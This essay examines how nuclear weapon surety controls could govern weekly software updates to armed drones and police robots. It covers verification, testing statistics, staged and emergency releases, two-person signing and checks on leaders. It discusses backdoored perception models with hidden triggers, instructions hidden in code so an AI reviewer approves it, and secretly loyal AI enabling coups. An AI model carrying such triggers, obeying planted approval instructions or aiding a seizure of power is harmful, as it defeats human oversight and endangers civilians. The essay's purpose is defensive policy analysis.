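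Verification quickly gets harder as networks grow. Each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. A verification program can rule out many of these at once, but in the worst case its running time may still grow exponentially. Later programs have handled some networks with millions of weights, usually for narrow questions, such as whether slight changes in the brightness of a particular picture could change the network's answer. No existing method can prove broad safety properties of a large language model.

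Formal verification also requires someone to state the property in mathematical terms, and faster computers would not make that easier. The collision system receives distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can define "straight ahead and approaching" exactly, but a camera network receives pixels, and nobody can write a formula that covers every picture of an ambulance. Formal verification is therefore most promising for small networks that control movement and for the monitor, where the inputs and limits are numbers.

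### How much can testing show?

The main evidence about a large object-recognition network has to come from testing each version. Statistical methods can measure how much evidence a given number of tests provides.

Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that a new version fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995, so the army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,740 trials in total. For a limit of one failure in a million, it needs about three million trials without a failure.

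The calculation applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. If they flew every trial over desert in clear weather, the result does not apply to a snowy town. The trials also have to be independent. Pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so 3,000 pictures from ten flights may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

Statistical testing offers no protection against a hidden trigger. An insider could train the network to ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof. If none of the 3,000 test vehicles has the pattern, the network can pass every trial and still miss every vehicle that does. The statistics would be correct for vehicles without the pattern, but an enemy who knows the pattern could paint it on every tank.

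Repeated updates give a developer more chances to pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing this test. If a developer submitted nine such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is about 37%. Testers should therefore count every attempt, including the failed ones. They also need fresh tests, because a developer who has seen the old ones may train the network to pass them. The nuclear practice of keeping the verifier's tests secret is as useful here as for ordinary code.

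Comparing a new version with the previous one can reveal changes that a total score hides. Suppose the old version identified 9,400 of 10,000 pictures correctly and the new one identifies 9,500. The new version may have corrected 300 of the old version's errors while getting 200 other pictures wrong that the old version got right. If most of those 200 show ambulances, officials should reject the update. Testers can find such errors with little effort by running both versions on the same pictures and examining every case where the answers differ.

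### Approving changes in advance

Full testing and review of every version may take too long if a model changes every few weeks. US medical device regulation offers a way to approve a range of changes beforehand. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

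- a description of the changes that the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application to release updates that stay within it. A company might retrain software that finds tumours to also work with images from a new scanner, if the new version passes the agreed tests. If the company wanted the software to diagnose a different disease, it would normally have to apply again.

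The same method could apply to updates for a drone that finds tanks. An approved plan might allow the developer to retrain the network on better pictures of the same types of tank, provided that it met a minimum score for each type and mistook no more than a set number of civilian vehicles for tanks. Adding trucks to the list of targets would fall outside the plan. Officials would have to agree on these limits before anyone was under pressure to release a particular version, which should make the limits harder to relax. Directive 3000.09 sets no such numerical limits.

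However, the medical scheme relies on the manufacturer being honest, because the manufacturer normally runs the tests itself and keeps the records for inspectors. An insider could train a backdoor into a version that meets every target in the plan, and the update would reach users without another review. A military or police scheme would need an independent organisation to run secret tests on each release and confirm that the fielded weights are the ones it tested. Even then, the tests could catch a backdoor only if they happened to trigger it.

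## Which nuclear controls could govern updates to autonomous forces?

Armies and police forces could adopt most of the nuclear controls on who releases an update and which version runs. They would have to modify the controls on what the update does, because an independent verifier cannot read a learned model the way it reads ordinary code. Partition, which separates critical software from software that changes often, transfers least well. It can protect the limits on an autonomous weapon, such as where it may attack, but not the choice of target if that choice depends on a model that engineers retrain every week.

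### The controls one by one

| Control | What it prevents | What it needs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of approved versions | Units running software that nobody approved | A unique identifier for each version, and machines that check the register | Whole |
| Impact statement for each change | A change escaping review because its makers call it minor | Reviewers who need not accept the makers' estimate | Altered |
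| Independent verifier with hidden tests | Errors and sabotage that the developer's tests miss | A separate organisation and a steady supply of new test data | Altered |
| Direct reporting of suspected sabotage | An accomplice burying the finding | A recipient outside the program office | Whole, if a recipient exists |
| Two-person release | One person sending out an update alone | Two keys, held by people who understand the evidence | Whole |
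| Personnel screening | People with known risks gaining access | Background checks and continuing supervision | Altered |
| Tamper checks at start-up | Changed or unapproved software running | Trusted hardware in every machine | Whole, with a different response in flight |
| Stop command that needs only one person | A weapon continuing after people withdraw consent | A radio link, or limits that work without one | Altered |

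The U.S. Air Force updates its nuclear register monthly, which is too slow for weekly software releases. It requires units to compare the identification markings on nuclear support equipment with the register once a year. A drone would have to check the register automatically whenever it connected to its base. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a similar check in the company's data centres, where a program confirms at least once a day that running software still meets the current policy.

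The register must also make drones reject versions that officials have withdrawn. A version's digital signature normally stays valid after withdrawal, so without this check an insider could install an old release with a known weakness, and the drone would accept it as genuine.

Only people with a government network connection and an access card can consult the nuclear register, and NATO host nations receive an extract. Armies have similar reasons to keep their registers secret. A police register should be public, so that a defendant's lawyer can find out which version of a facial recognition system was running at the time of an arrest.

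An impact statement for a weekly update could be a single page listing the new training data, the test cases on which the model's answers changed, and any changes to settings. Officials outside the program office should decide whether the update is routine, as the process owners do for nuclear software.

The independent verifier can still keep its tests secret, but it will use them up quickly. If it tests each weekly release on 5,000 pictures and then retires them, it will need 260,000 new pictures a year. Reusing some pictures would save money but make it easier for a dishonest developer to game the tests.

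Direct reporting of sabotage requires very few resources. An army could send the reports to its inspector general, but a police force that buys from a manufacturer has no obvious recipient, so a national regulator would have to receive them. Because model audits raise many false alarms, the recipient should hold the release and investigate quietly before accusing anyone.

It would be too expensive to apply nuclear personnel screening to everyone who contributes to a learned model, including open source programmers and the people who label training pictures. A service could screen only those who sign releases, write hidden tests or manage keys. The rest of the system would then have to guard against harmful contributions from unscreened people.

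The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, shows how a trusted contributor can hide malicious code in a software update. An engineer discovered it by chance in March 2024. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years and become a maintainer, although nobody had confirmed the person's identity. Part of the attack was in the released package but not in the public source repository, so a verifier who rebuilt the package from the repository and compared the two might have caught it.

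A drone that detects tampering in flight cannot simply shut down, so it should lock its weapon and fly home under a simple backup program. Each drone should also contain only the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. An enemy who captured a drone could then study its software but could not sign an update for the others.

The stop command could borrow from the nuclear rules, which require two distinct human actions to release a weapon but only one to withdraw consent. The Department of the Air Force can make stopping easy because it generally treats a nuclear weapon's failure to activate as a problem of reliability, not safety. But with drones that defend a base, a false stop could get people killed. Any operator should be able to stop the drones under his control, but only a few duty officers, each acting alone, should be able to stop the whole fleet. Restarting the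 fleet should take two people.

### What can partition still protect?

The nuclear rules prohibit critical software from processing any input from continuously delivered software. An autonomous weapon cannot meet that condition if engineers update its perception model every week. This model is the neural network that identifies objects in camera images, and its output starts an attack, so it would count as critical by analogy with the nuclear definitions. Every new version would then need an NSCCA, which nobody can complete for a neural network.

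A less strict design would use a runtime monitor, the "authority core", to enforce the limits on force. The core would run on its own processor and rarely change. The model could request an attack, but only the core could pass the request on to the weapon. This design is a proposal and does not describe a weapon in service. It is weaker than the nuclear partition because the core must receive messages from frequently updated software. Engineers can reduce this danger by giving requests a short, fixed format and making the core discard anything else.

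The core could control who may command the drone, where it may use force, when a human must approve an attack, and how people can stop it.

Command is the easiest of these to separate, because the core can check the digital signature on each order without using the perception model. The list of authorised commanders will change whenever officers change posts, so the core needs a two-person procedure for updating the list without changing the core's code.

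To enforce an approved area, the core has to determine the drone's position for itself. A drone inside the area could still fire at something outside it, so the core also needs its own measurement of the target's position, for instance from a laser rangefinder. The Department of the Air Force requires nuclear software to block arming if a fault has compromised the location of the weapon or the target. A drone should likewise lock its weapon when it no longer has a reliable position. Heavy jamming would then disarm many drones, which commanders may find hard to accept.

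The core can require a signed human approval for each attack that expires after, say, 30 seconds. But the operator decides from a picture, and he may approve an attack on a tractor if the updated model has labelled it as a tank. The drone should therefore also send him the unprocessed picture by a route the model cannot alter.

The core cannot apply a rule such as "ask a human before attacking a building, but not before attacking a tank", because only the perception model can tell a building from a tank. Its rules have to depend on things it can measure itself, such as the area, the time and the number of shots already fired.

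Another design would let the drone attack unless an operator objected within a few seconds. The nuclear manual advises against such designs, giving the example of a system that prearms a weapon unless the operator activates a switch. A drone operator who was distracted, or whose radio the enemy had jammed, would count as consenting.

The setting that requires human approval also needs protection from faults. Nuclear software must store its commands and states as complex patterns of ones and zeros, so that an error in two bits cannot turn one valid value into another. If the drone stored "approval required" as a single bit, an error in that bit could turn the requirement off.

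The core can make each drone's authority to attack expire after two hours or two shots unless an operator renews it. This limits the damage from a bad update even if the enemy jams the stop command. However, 500 armed drones could still fire up to 1,000 shots before needing renewal, so commanders should also restrict how many drones have that authority at once.

The nuclear rules suggest a safer role for a model that changes every week. Navigation information that can only block a launch or release does not need an NSATE, provided that it plays no part in validating the target's location. Similarly, a model that recognises ambulances could be allowed to block an attack but not to request one. A faulty update could not then start an attack, but it might stop the drone from attacking legitimate targets or remove a protection that crews had come to rely on.

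An army could also require two models to recognise a target before a drone attacks it. Engineers would update one model weekly and the other once a year, after much longer testing. If each recognises 95% of tanks, both will recognise between 90% and 95%. A malicious weekly update could not make the drone attack something that the yearly model did not recognise as a target. But the drone also could not attack a tank under new camouflage that defeated the yearly model, and new camouflage is one of the main reasons for updating weekly.

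The core cannot prevent the drone from mistaking a tractor for a tank inside the approved area if attacks there do not each need human approval. The army would depend on its tests of each version to prevent such mistakes, so it should require human approval wherever civilians may be present. Police can set stricter limits than armies because they should seldom need a machine to use force without an officer's decision, and their core could prohibit such force altogether.

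### A fleet of 500 drones

Suppose an army has 500 drones. Their authority core changes once a year, and the developer retrains their perception model every week. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and real numbers could be several times larger or smaller.

Full verification of one version takes a team 12 weeks, so with a single team the army can approve about four versions a year. Each is 12 weeks old when it reaches the drones and 24 weeks old when the next one replaces it. To check every weekly release, the army would need 12 teams working at once, and each version would still arrive 12 weeks after its release.

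Tiered verification matches the check to what the change could do:

- For retraining within limits that officials agreed in advance, the verifier runs its hidden tests and compares the new version with the old one from Monday to Thursday. From Friday to Sunday, 25 drones run both models, but only the old one can request an attack. If the results are good, two people release the new version to the fleet on Monday.
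- For a change outside those limits, such as a new type of target, the verifier takes four weeks. Senior officials may also have to approve it.
- For a change to the authority core, the verifier takes 20 weeks and performs an NSCCA.

With 48 routine updates, four larger ones and one change to the core, the verifier would have about 74 team-weeks of work a year, which two teams could manage. Fully verifying 52 releases would take 624 team-weeks.

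The weekend trial can catch common faults. If each of the 25 drones flies twice a day, they make 150 flights. A fault that appears in one flight in 100 has a 78% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that appears in one flight in 1,000 has only a 14% chance. The trial and the tests before it would probably miss a hidden trigger.

Now suppose that on a Tuesday the enemy starts covering its tanks with netting, and the model mistakes them for bushes. The developer has a new version that evening, but it is too late for that week's tests and would normally reach the drones 13 days later. An expiring emergency release could get it to some of them the next morning, under these conditions:

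- The new version passes a six-hour set of hidden tests.
- Two people sign it, one of them from outside both the developer and the program office.
- It goes to only 50 drones, in the area where the enemy is using the netting.
- A human must approve every attack by those drones.
- It cannot change the authority core.
- It expires after 14 days, which gives the verifier time to finish the routine tests and the weekend trial.

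| | Full verification, one team | Tiered verification, routine update | Emergency release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until drones receive the new version | 12 weeks | 1 week | Overnight |
| Average age of the version in use | 18 weeks | 1.5 weeks | About 1 week |
| Drones that receive it | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Main weakness | Drones fly with old software | Short tests may miss rare faults | Very little testing |

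The army must not let anyone renew an emergency release without the routine tests. Otherwise, 26 emergency releases in a row would cover a whole year, and the emergency route would become the normal one. The authority core should also enforce the expiry date, using a clock that the updated software cannot set, so that a malicious release cannot postpone its own expiry. If a release expires during a flight, the core should lock the weapon but change the software only after the drone has landed.

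If the verifier has not approved the new version when the emergency release expires, the drones go back to a version that cannot recognise tanks under netting. The army may then have to rely on human operators to find those tanks, and this inconvenience gives everyone a reason to complete the tests.

Google also lets developers override the usual check in an emergency by submitting a justification. The system then keeps a snapshot of the code and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google accepts unreviewed code in these cases because its first priority is to restore the service. An army should require a second signature even in an emergency, because a bad update to a weapon can kill people.

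The limit of 50 drones guards against mistakes as well as sabotage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its customers' Windows computers through a channel for rapid updates. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages, and it later introduced staged releases for that channel.

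Critics of verification are right that delay can cause harm. Suppose the fleet examines 10,000 vehicles a week. The present version wrongly labels 20 of them as tanks, and the new version would wrongly label only ten. Waiting 12 weeks for the new version instead of one adds 110 errors. But a faulty release that made 200 errors a week would add 180 in its first week. Full verification is therefore worth the delay only if it often catches serious faults that the four-day tests miss. The army could measure how often it does by putting a sample of routine updates through both the four-day tests and full verification.

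### Can two people release updates quickly?

Google's experience suggests that similar controls can govern software updates, at least for ordinary code. Most of its source code requires approval from at least one engineer other than the author. An isolated build system then compiles the program and signs a certificate listing the source code and settings it used. When someone tries to run the program, a central controller checks the certificate against the service's policy and blocks the program if it does not comply, even if that person has permission to run it. Settings and policy changes go through the same review as code.

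Human review is slow, but it happens only once for each change, and the check each time a program starts is automatic. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) write in *How Google Does It* that Google starts more than four billion containers, or packaged programs, a week. The same approved program may start many times, so engineers do not have to review each start. A computer can therefore enforce two-person approval on a far larger scale than any fleet of drones would need.

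The evidence comes from Google itself, which does not report how many malicious changes the system has stopped. The company also allows looser policies for services that do not handle sensitive data, and it often cannot apply the same review to changes by outside open source developers. Most importantly for autonomous weapons, it found that human review before release does not suit the rapid development of machine learning code. It uses "alternative controls" for that code but does not describe them.

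SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open standard that includes key ideas from Google's system. At the highest level in SLSA's *Source*, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the one from which developers build releases. If the author edits the change after approval, the reviewers must review it again. Approval also covers only one destination, so a developer who gets code approved for an experiment needs another review to move it into a weapon.

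The standard requires text changes to be shown to reviewers in a form that people can read, but only recommends this for other files. A reviewer would learn nothing from a list of a million changed weights, so the two people who release a perception model need to see how its behaviour has changed. The independent verifier could give them every test picture on which the old and new versions disagree, with the most serious errors first.

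A small supplier of police robots might not be able to meet the whole standard at once. In a report on its drafting work, SLSA (2025) discussed letting producers claim two-party review before they met the other requirements. Two-party review would be a sensible first step for such a supplier because it needs less new technology than secure builds or signed records.

AI developers' public statements are weaker evidence. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, its measures included two-party authorisation for access to model weights, but the main aim was to prevent theft. That same month, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, which made it give a set response on a political topic. The company promised new measures to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. For a two-person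 rule to be of much use, the system has to reject changes made by one person alone.

The order in which an army introduces the checks also matters. According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google began by only monitoring for violations, but its staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, it now usually blocks violations after a brief trial. An army could do the same with a new drone, and keep the monitoring period short for older drones before enforcing the rule. Lees and Chuvakin also recommend keeping the release policy, the list of approved signers and the signatures in separate projects. For a weapon, this means no single administrator should be able to change the rules, appoint the signers and approve a release.

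### Can an AI agent be one of the two people?

An AI agent should not count as one of the two people, although it can be useful as an extra reviewer. The nuclear rules require two humans, and SLSA also defines a "trusted person" as a human. SLSA has a separate category, the "trusted robot", for automation whose identity and code no one can influence alone.

The standard accepts a change if one trusted person wrote it and another reviewed it, or if two trusted people reviewed it. Two humans therefore have to review any change that an AI agent submits by itself. A harder case is when an engineer asks an agent to write the code and submits it under his own name. He counts as the author, so only one other person has to review the change, even if he has barely read it. For weapons, he should count as one of the two people only if he has reviewed the final version as carefully as he would someone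 else's work.

Organisations that follow SLSA may also permanently exempt an automated tool from two-party review, for example so that it can update the outside libraries a program uses. This is convenient for a website, but armed systems should not allow it, because an attacker who corrupted one of those libraries could use the exemption to get malicious code into a weapon.

The main problem with an AI reviewer is that it may not be independent of the person submitting the change. SLSA warns that one person who controls both a personal account and a robot account with review rights can defeat two-party review. Its remedies are to bar robots from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviewers. An AI agent makes this attack easier, because whoever writes its instructions can influence its verdict. An insider could also hide instructions in the code for the agent to approve it.

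Having one agent check another's code does not solve the problem if both run on the same model. They may miss the same errors, much as the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs. A backdoor planted during the model's training would affect every copy. Security Boulevard's *Coding Agents Widen Your Supply Chain Attack Surface* (2026) explains that most defences against supply chain attacks do not account for this, because their designers assumed that an engineer was making the decisions in the build process.

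The case for AI reviewers is that they can read every line of a long change and do not get tired or feel loyal to a colleague. If a human reviewer misses half of all sabotage and an AI reviewer catches half of the rest, only a quarter gets through. An army can get this benefit by letting the AI reviewer block a release and require another review, without giving it a signing key or having it replace either human. If someone corrupted the AI reviewer, it could delay an update or fail to object to one, but it could not approve one.

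### Rubber-stamping and cost

Someone who signs a release every week may soon stop reading the evidence, as the officers at Malmstrom stopped taking their tests seriously. Tiered verification helps by giving the two signers a short list of changes in behaviour instead of a long report. It also helps if one signer comes from the command that will fly the drones, since its crews will bear the consequences of the update.

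The army can test the signers too. Suppose the verifier secretly plants a serious fault in five releases a year and marks those releases so that no drone will accept them. A signer who approves everything will fail the first test. One who has a 50% chance of noticing each fault has about a 3% chance of catching all five. When signers miss faults, the army should give them better evidence or more time before it resorts to punishment, or they may start warning each other about the tests.

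Signers also need to be able to refuse, but the Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum makes refusing harder than approving. For software releases, both signers should have to record the evidence they relied on, so that approving an update takes as much effort as refusing it.

The cost to each user depends mostly on how many users share a verifier. If the two teams in the example had ten people each, at $250,000 a year per person, verification would cost $5 million a year, or $10,000 per drone. An army could probably afford that for an armed drone. A police force with five drones could not afford its own verifier. If 1,000 forces used the same software, they could share one for $5,000 a year each. They would then depend on a single organisation, where an insider could affect all of them, so each force should still keep its own second signature on each release.

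## Would these controls stop the people in charge from misusing an update?

The nuclear controls mostly would not stop them, because they are designed to protect the chain of command from people below and outside it, on the assumption that orders from the top are legitimate. If a president wanted an update that let armed drones act against his own parliament, he could order it through the proper offices, and the controls would help ensure that he got exactly the software he ordered. They would slow him down because many people have to take part, but the surety rules don't give any of those people the job of asking whether he should have the update.

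### The limit of competent authority

The second surety standard forbids deliberately arming, launching or releasing a nuclear weapon "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". Some exception is necessary, because a weapon that could never be used would not deter an attack. However, the standard contains no test for telling a competent authority from a usurper and no limit on what a competent authority may order.

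A scheme for drones would have the same gap. Suppose a president wants the authority core, the small protected program that limits a drone's use of force, to accept attack orders only from his office and to allow attacks in the capital. Officials write both changes into the requirements, and the developer writes the code. The independent verifier takes its test objectives from the approved requirements, so it checks whether the drones obey only the president's office and finds that they do. It also searches for hidden functions and finds none, because the dangerous function is in the specification. Two people then sign the release, with all the documents in order.

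The verifier's independence does little to prevent misuse by the people in charge. Department of the Air Force rules say a government verifier and developer can have the same major commander or agency director, and everyone above that level, up to the president, commands both.

Secrecy also helps the leader. Nondisclosure agreements keep a saboteur from learning the tests, but they also leave an engineer who thinks an update is unlawful with few people to tell, since the Safety Center that receives the verifier's report is part of the Air Force. US law protects service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. The engineer would still have to work out for himself what he could lawfully reveal, and the software manual doesn't provide a way to report concerns outside the executive branch.

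The controls restrict a leader who wants to act in secret. A minister who asked a programmer to add a hidden command would face the same checks as any other saboteur, because the verifier would search for the command and the drones would reject an unapproved version. He could still misuse an update in ways he was willing to order in front of dozens of officials. How much this protects a country depends on whether those officials, and the people who operate the weapons, would object.

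### When nobody is left to refuse

In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace most of the people whose objections can restrain a leader. They note that even dictators need others to fight, administer and produce for them. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd, or who doubt that a coup will succeed, have often limited what a leader could do. If machines fully replaced those soldiers and obeyed one person, that person could seize power without persuading anybody.

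The report distinguishes three dangers:

- A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to demand that their machines obey him.
- Somebody could make the systems secretly loyal. The head of an AI company might have one generation of AI build the loyalty into the next, until it reached the military. An audit at the time of purchase might then come too late.
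- A few people could have sole access to the most capable AI, and use it to hack into military systems or to build weapons in secret.

The nuclear controls mainly guard against secret loyalty, which is a form of sabotage, although nobody can yet reliably search a large neural network for it. They do little to prevent open loyalty, which updates make easier to arrange. A leader could change whom a whole fleet obeys in one night, whereas replacing disloyal officers takes months and attracts attention.

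Davidson and his colleagues describe AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, and their argument is strongest for forces with hardly any humans. A drone fleet that needs mechanics, fuel crews and operators still contains people who can refuse. But a coup does not require a whole army. Some of the more than 200 successful coups that Forethought counts between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions, as long as other units stayed out of the way.

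One of the report's remedies is training military AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup. This would restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse orders, but it has four problems. Commanders may not trust a machine to decide which orders are legal, and an enemy might learn to trigger the refusal with false evidence. Nobody can verify that a learned model would refuse in situations the testers did not try. Whoever controls the updates can also retrain the model to stop refusing. A fixed limit in the authority core, such as a ban on armed flight over the country's own cities, is cruder but much easier to check. It still needs protection from the leader, who could order engineers to remove it.

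### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver explains why the nuclear controls go no further by describing the central problem of nuclear command, which he calls the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. He described the dilemma again in Senate testimony summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017). A measure that helps meet one demand tends to make the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that stops a thief can also stop a crew whose codes arrive late.

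In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver distinguishes two ways for civilians to control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilians keep the means to prevent the military from using the weapons. Under delegative control, they give the military the ability to use them and trust it to obey. The United States began with assertive control. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, had custody of the bombs, and President Truman refused to hand them over to the military in 1948. The armed forces gradually took custody during the 1950s, partly because the weapons had to be ready at short notice. Code-operated locks later restored some civilian control.

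This history is a precedent for giving a key to someone outside the armed forces, but it also shows that military urgency can weaken such an arrangement. The arrangement was never a check on the president, who appointed the commissioners.

The "never" in Feaver's dilemma rules out use without authority, but not authorized use for a bad purpose. He argues in *Armed Servants* (2003) that elected civilians have a right to be wrong, because officers who obeyed only the orders they agreed with would be ruling the country themselves. A soldier's refusal is therefore a safeguard against a tyrant but a danger to an elected government. Davidson and his colleagues in effect add a demand that the weapons should not help even a lawful commander seize power.

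The United States relies on people to keep a president from misusing nuclear weapons. Feaver told the senators that a president who wanted to strike without an imminent threat "would require lots of people cooperating with him", and that their questions would slow him down (The Washington Times, 2017). Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, said at the same hearing that officers could refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not exactly know. The witnesses had reason to see these people as a safeguard, but an autonomous force may not have them.

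### Moscow, August 1991

The attempted coup against the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev shows what can happen when "competent authority" is in dispute. On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials, apparently led by the head of the KGB (the Soviet security service), cut him off at his holiday house in Crimea. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, joined mainly to stop the signing of a treaty he thought would break up the country, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995).

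Gorbachev, Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, each had a Cheget, a briefcase containing equipment for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, counts both Yazov and Moiseev as supporters of the coup, which would mean the plotters held two of the three devices. Moiseev's position is less certain, since the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction after describing him as a supporter.

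The plotters could disable the president's device without a code because the KGB ran his communications. At 4.32 p.m. every line to his house went dead, including those of the officers who looked after the briefcase about 100 metres away. One of the plotters, General Valentin Varennikov, told the duty officer that this was how it should be and would last 24 hours. The next day the General Staff ordered the crew back to Moscow, and they erased the device's memory and flew there with it.

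Witnesses disagree about whether anyone could then have launched a missile. The colonel in charge of the General Staff's briefcase unit testified that the whole control system stopped working without the president's terminal. The head of the Soviet military-industrial commission said the General Staff could still have retaliated against an attack. *Whose Nuclear Button?*, in The Moscow Times, reports that Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded that the generals had never needed the president's approval. According to the newspaper, the briefcase sent only permission, while the military had the separate codes that let missiles fire. The accounts can be reconciled if the normal launch route was closed but a manual one was still open.

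Several officers seem to have kept the weapons away from the plotters. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any nuclear orders the plotters gave. Operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases, and Moiseev later claimed that he had changed the codes. Under the succession rules, a spare Cheget should have gone to Vice President Gennady Yanaev, whom the plotters had installed as acting president, but Tsypkin found no evidence that he received one. Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the arsenal, and that the weakness was political. The keepers of the briefcase and their superiors let the KGB break the chain of command because they were used to fearing it.

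Conventional troops came closer to deciding the outcome of the coup. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader who was resisting it from the parliament building, said that about 20 commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit refused, one by one, to storm the building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*. Yeltsin had reason to praise them. In The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), the commentator Alexander Golts wrote that military leaders refused because they had no faith in the plotters and expected to be blamed for any killing. The plotters would not put their orders in writing, and politicians had disowned the army after earlier attacks on civilians.

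The Institute for National Strategic Studies gives the officers even less credit. Almost all the top commanders obeyed at first and sent tanks into Moscow, and nobody objected at the meeting to plan the assault on parliament. Yazov called off the troops when he heard how large the crowds were, because he feared a massacre and perhaps a civil war.

On any of these accounts, the coup failed because people hesitated to use force, and many of them were waiting to see who would win. Drones have no careers to protect or trials to fear. If an update had already set whose commands a fleet of drones would accept, the plotters would have faced the same days of delay only if the drones' crews had hesitated.

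The KGB used the telephone lines to take away the president's nuclear authority, so the people who run an update network should not also be able to cut off everyone entitled to stop the drone fleet. If officers were right to want written orders, drones should accept a change to their limits only with a signed order, kept in a record that the signer cannot erase.

After the coup, the Soviet foreign minister said the missiles had stayed "under control of the competent bodies" (Los Angeles Times, *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*, 1991), but during the three days of the coup it had been unclear which bodies controlled them. US senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September, asked him about nuclear control and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

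### Checks from outside the executive

A remedy for misuse by a leader has to involve someone the leader cannot order or dismiss. Most of the possible remedies have precedents, though usually for decisions other than software updates.

| Remedy | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier that reports to the legislature | GAO's audits of weapon programmes | Can report misuse but not block it |
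| Inspector inside the executive | US inspectors general | The president may dismiss him |
| Approval by a court | US court for secret surveillance, created in 1978 | Judges depend on what the government shows them |
| Second key outside the executive | German parliament's vote on sending armed forces abroad; no known case for weapon software | Deadlock, delay |
| Public record of versions | Public logs of website certificates | Shows that a version exists, not what it does |
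| Local civilian approval for police | California's law on police equipment | Does not reach national forces |

A verifier that answered to the legislature would need the same access as the military's own verifier, including security clearances for its staff, the source code or weights, and the right to rebuild a release. Besides checking that the software met its requirements, it would also need to report any change to who may command the weapons, where they may use force, and when a human must approve that force. GAO already examines nuclear weapon programmes for Congress, although its auditors mostly study cost and schedule. Germany's parliament elects a commissioner for the armed forces who may visit any unit without notice.

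An inspector general is a useful check on a corrupt officer but a poor one on a president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found that the dismissals in the case before her were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Secretary of Defense may also stop an audit that would expose sensitive plans if he judges that national security requires it.

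Courts can work secretly and quickly. The US surveillance court hears applications to monitor suspected foreign agents, and in an emergency the attorney general may start the monitoring first and apply within seven days. The court usually hears only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser. Judges reviewing updates would need their own technical experts, or they would approve updates based on whatever summary the military gave them.

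The strongest remedy is to require a signature from someone outside the executive, because this can stop an update rather than just reveal it afterwards. Ordinary two-person release protects against one bad signer, but a leader can appoint both signers. The drone would therefore accept a new authority core only with a third signature, from someone answerable to the legislature or the courts. The drone's hardware would have to contain that person's public key, and replacing the key would require that person's consent. Inspectors would also have to examine new drones at the factory, because the leader could otherwise order some that don't require the third signature.

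Reformers have proposed similar checks on nuclear orders. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2017 hearing, senators discussed a law requiring congressional approval for nuclear use (*Nuclear Weapons Authority*, 2017). On The Burn Bag Podcast, Steve Fetter, a former White House science official, discussed his proposal that other top officials must agree before anyone carries out a nuclear order. If those officials served at the president's pleasure, the president could replace them before giving the order, so anyone whose approval is required also needs a fixed term.

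The military could keep a public record of software versions without revealing any code by publishing only the hash of each version. If drones refused to run any version whose hash was missing, a leader could not give 50 drones a special version without leaving a public trace. Web browsers already use this method, rejecting many website certificates that do not appear in public logs. An enemy could learn from the record how often the software changed, so an army might give it to legislators at once and publish it months later, but a coup could be over before the public saw it.

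For police, the outside authority can be local. Elected councils in California already vote on new uses of police equipment, and Oakland has had a citizens' commission since 2016 that advises its council on surveillance technology. A council could also hold a key required to install updates that add a weapon, widen the permitted use of force or let the machine make a decision that an officer makes now. A would-be autocrat would find it hard to win over hundreds of councils. But the key protects a city only if its machines reject updates that the manufacturer sends directly, and a council has no say over federal agents or the army.

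### Deadlock, delay and the constitution

All three witnesses at the 2017 hearing urged caution about changing nuclear launch procedures, because they thought the system already had layers of safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. Their caution carries less weight for updates, because the drones keep flying with the previous version if someone vetoes one, whereas vetoing a launch during an attack may deprive the country of the chance to respond.

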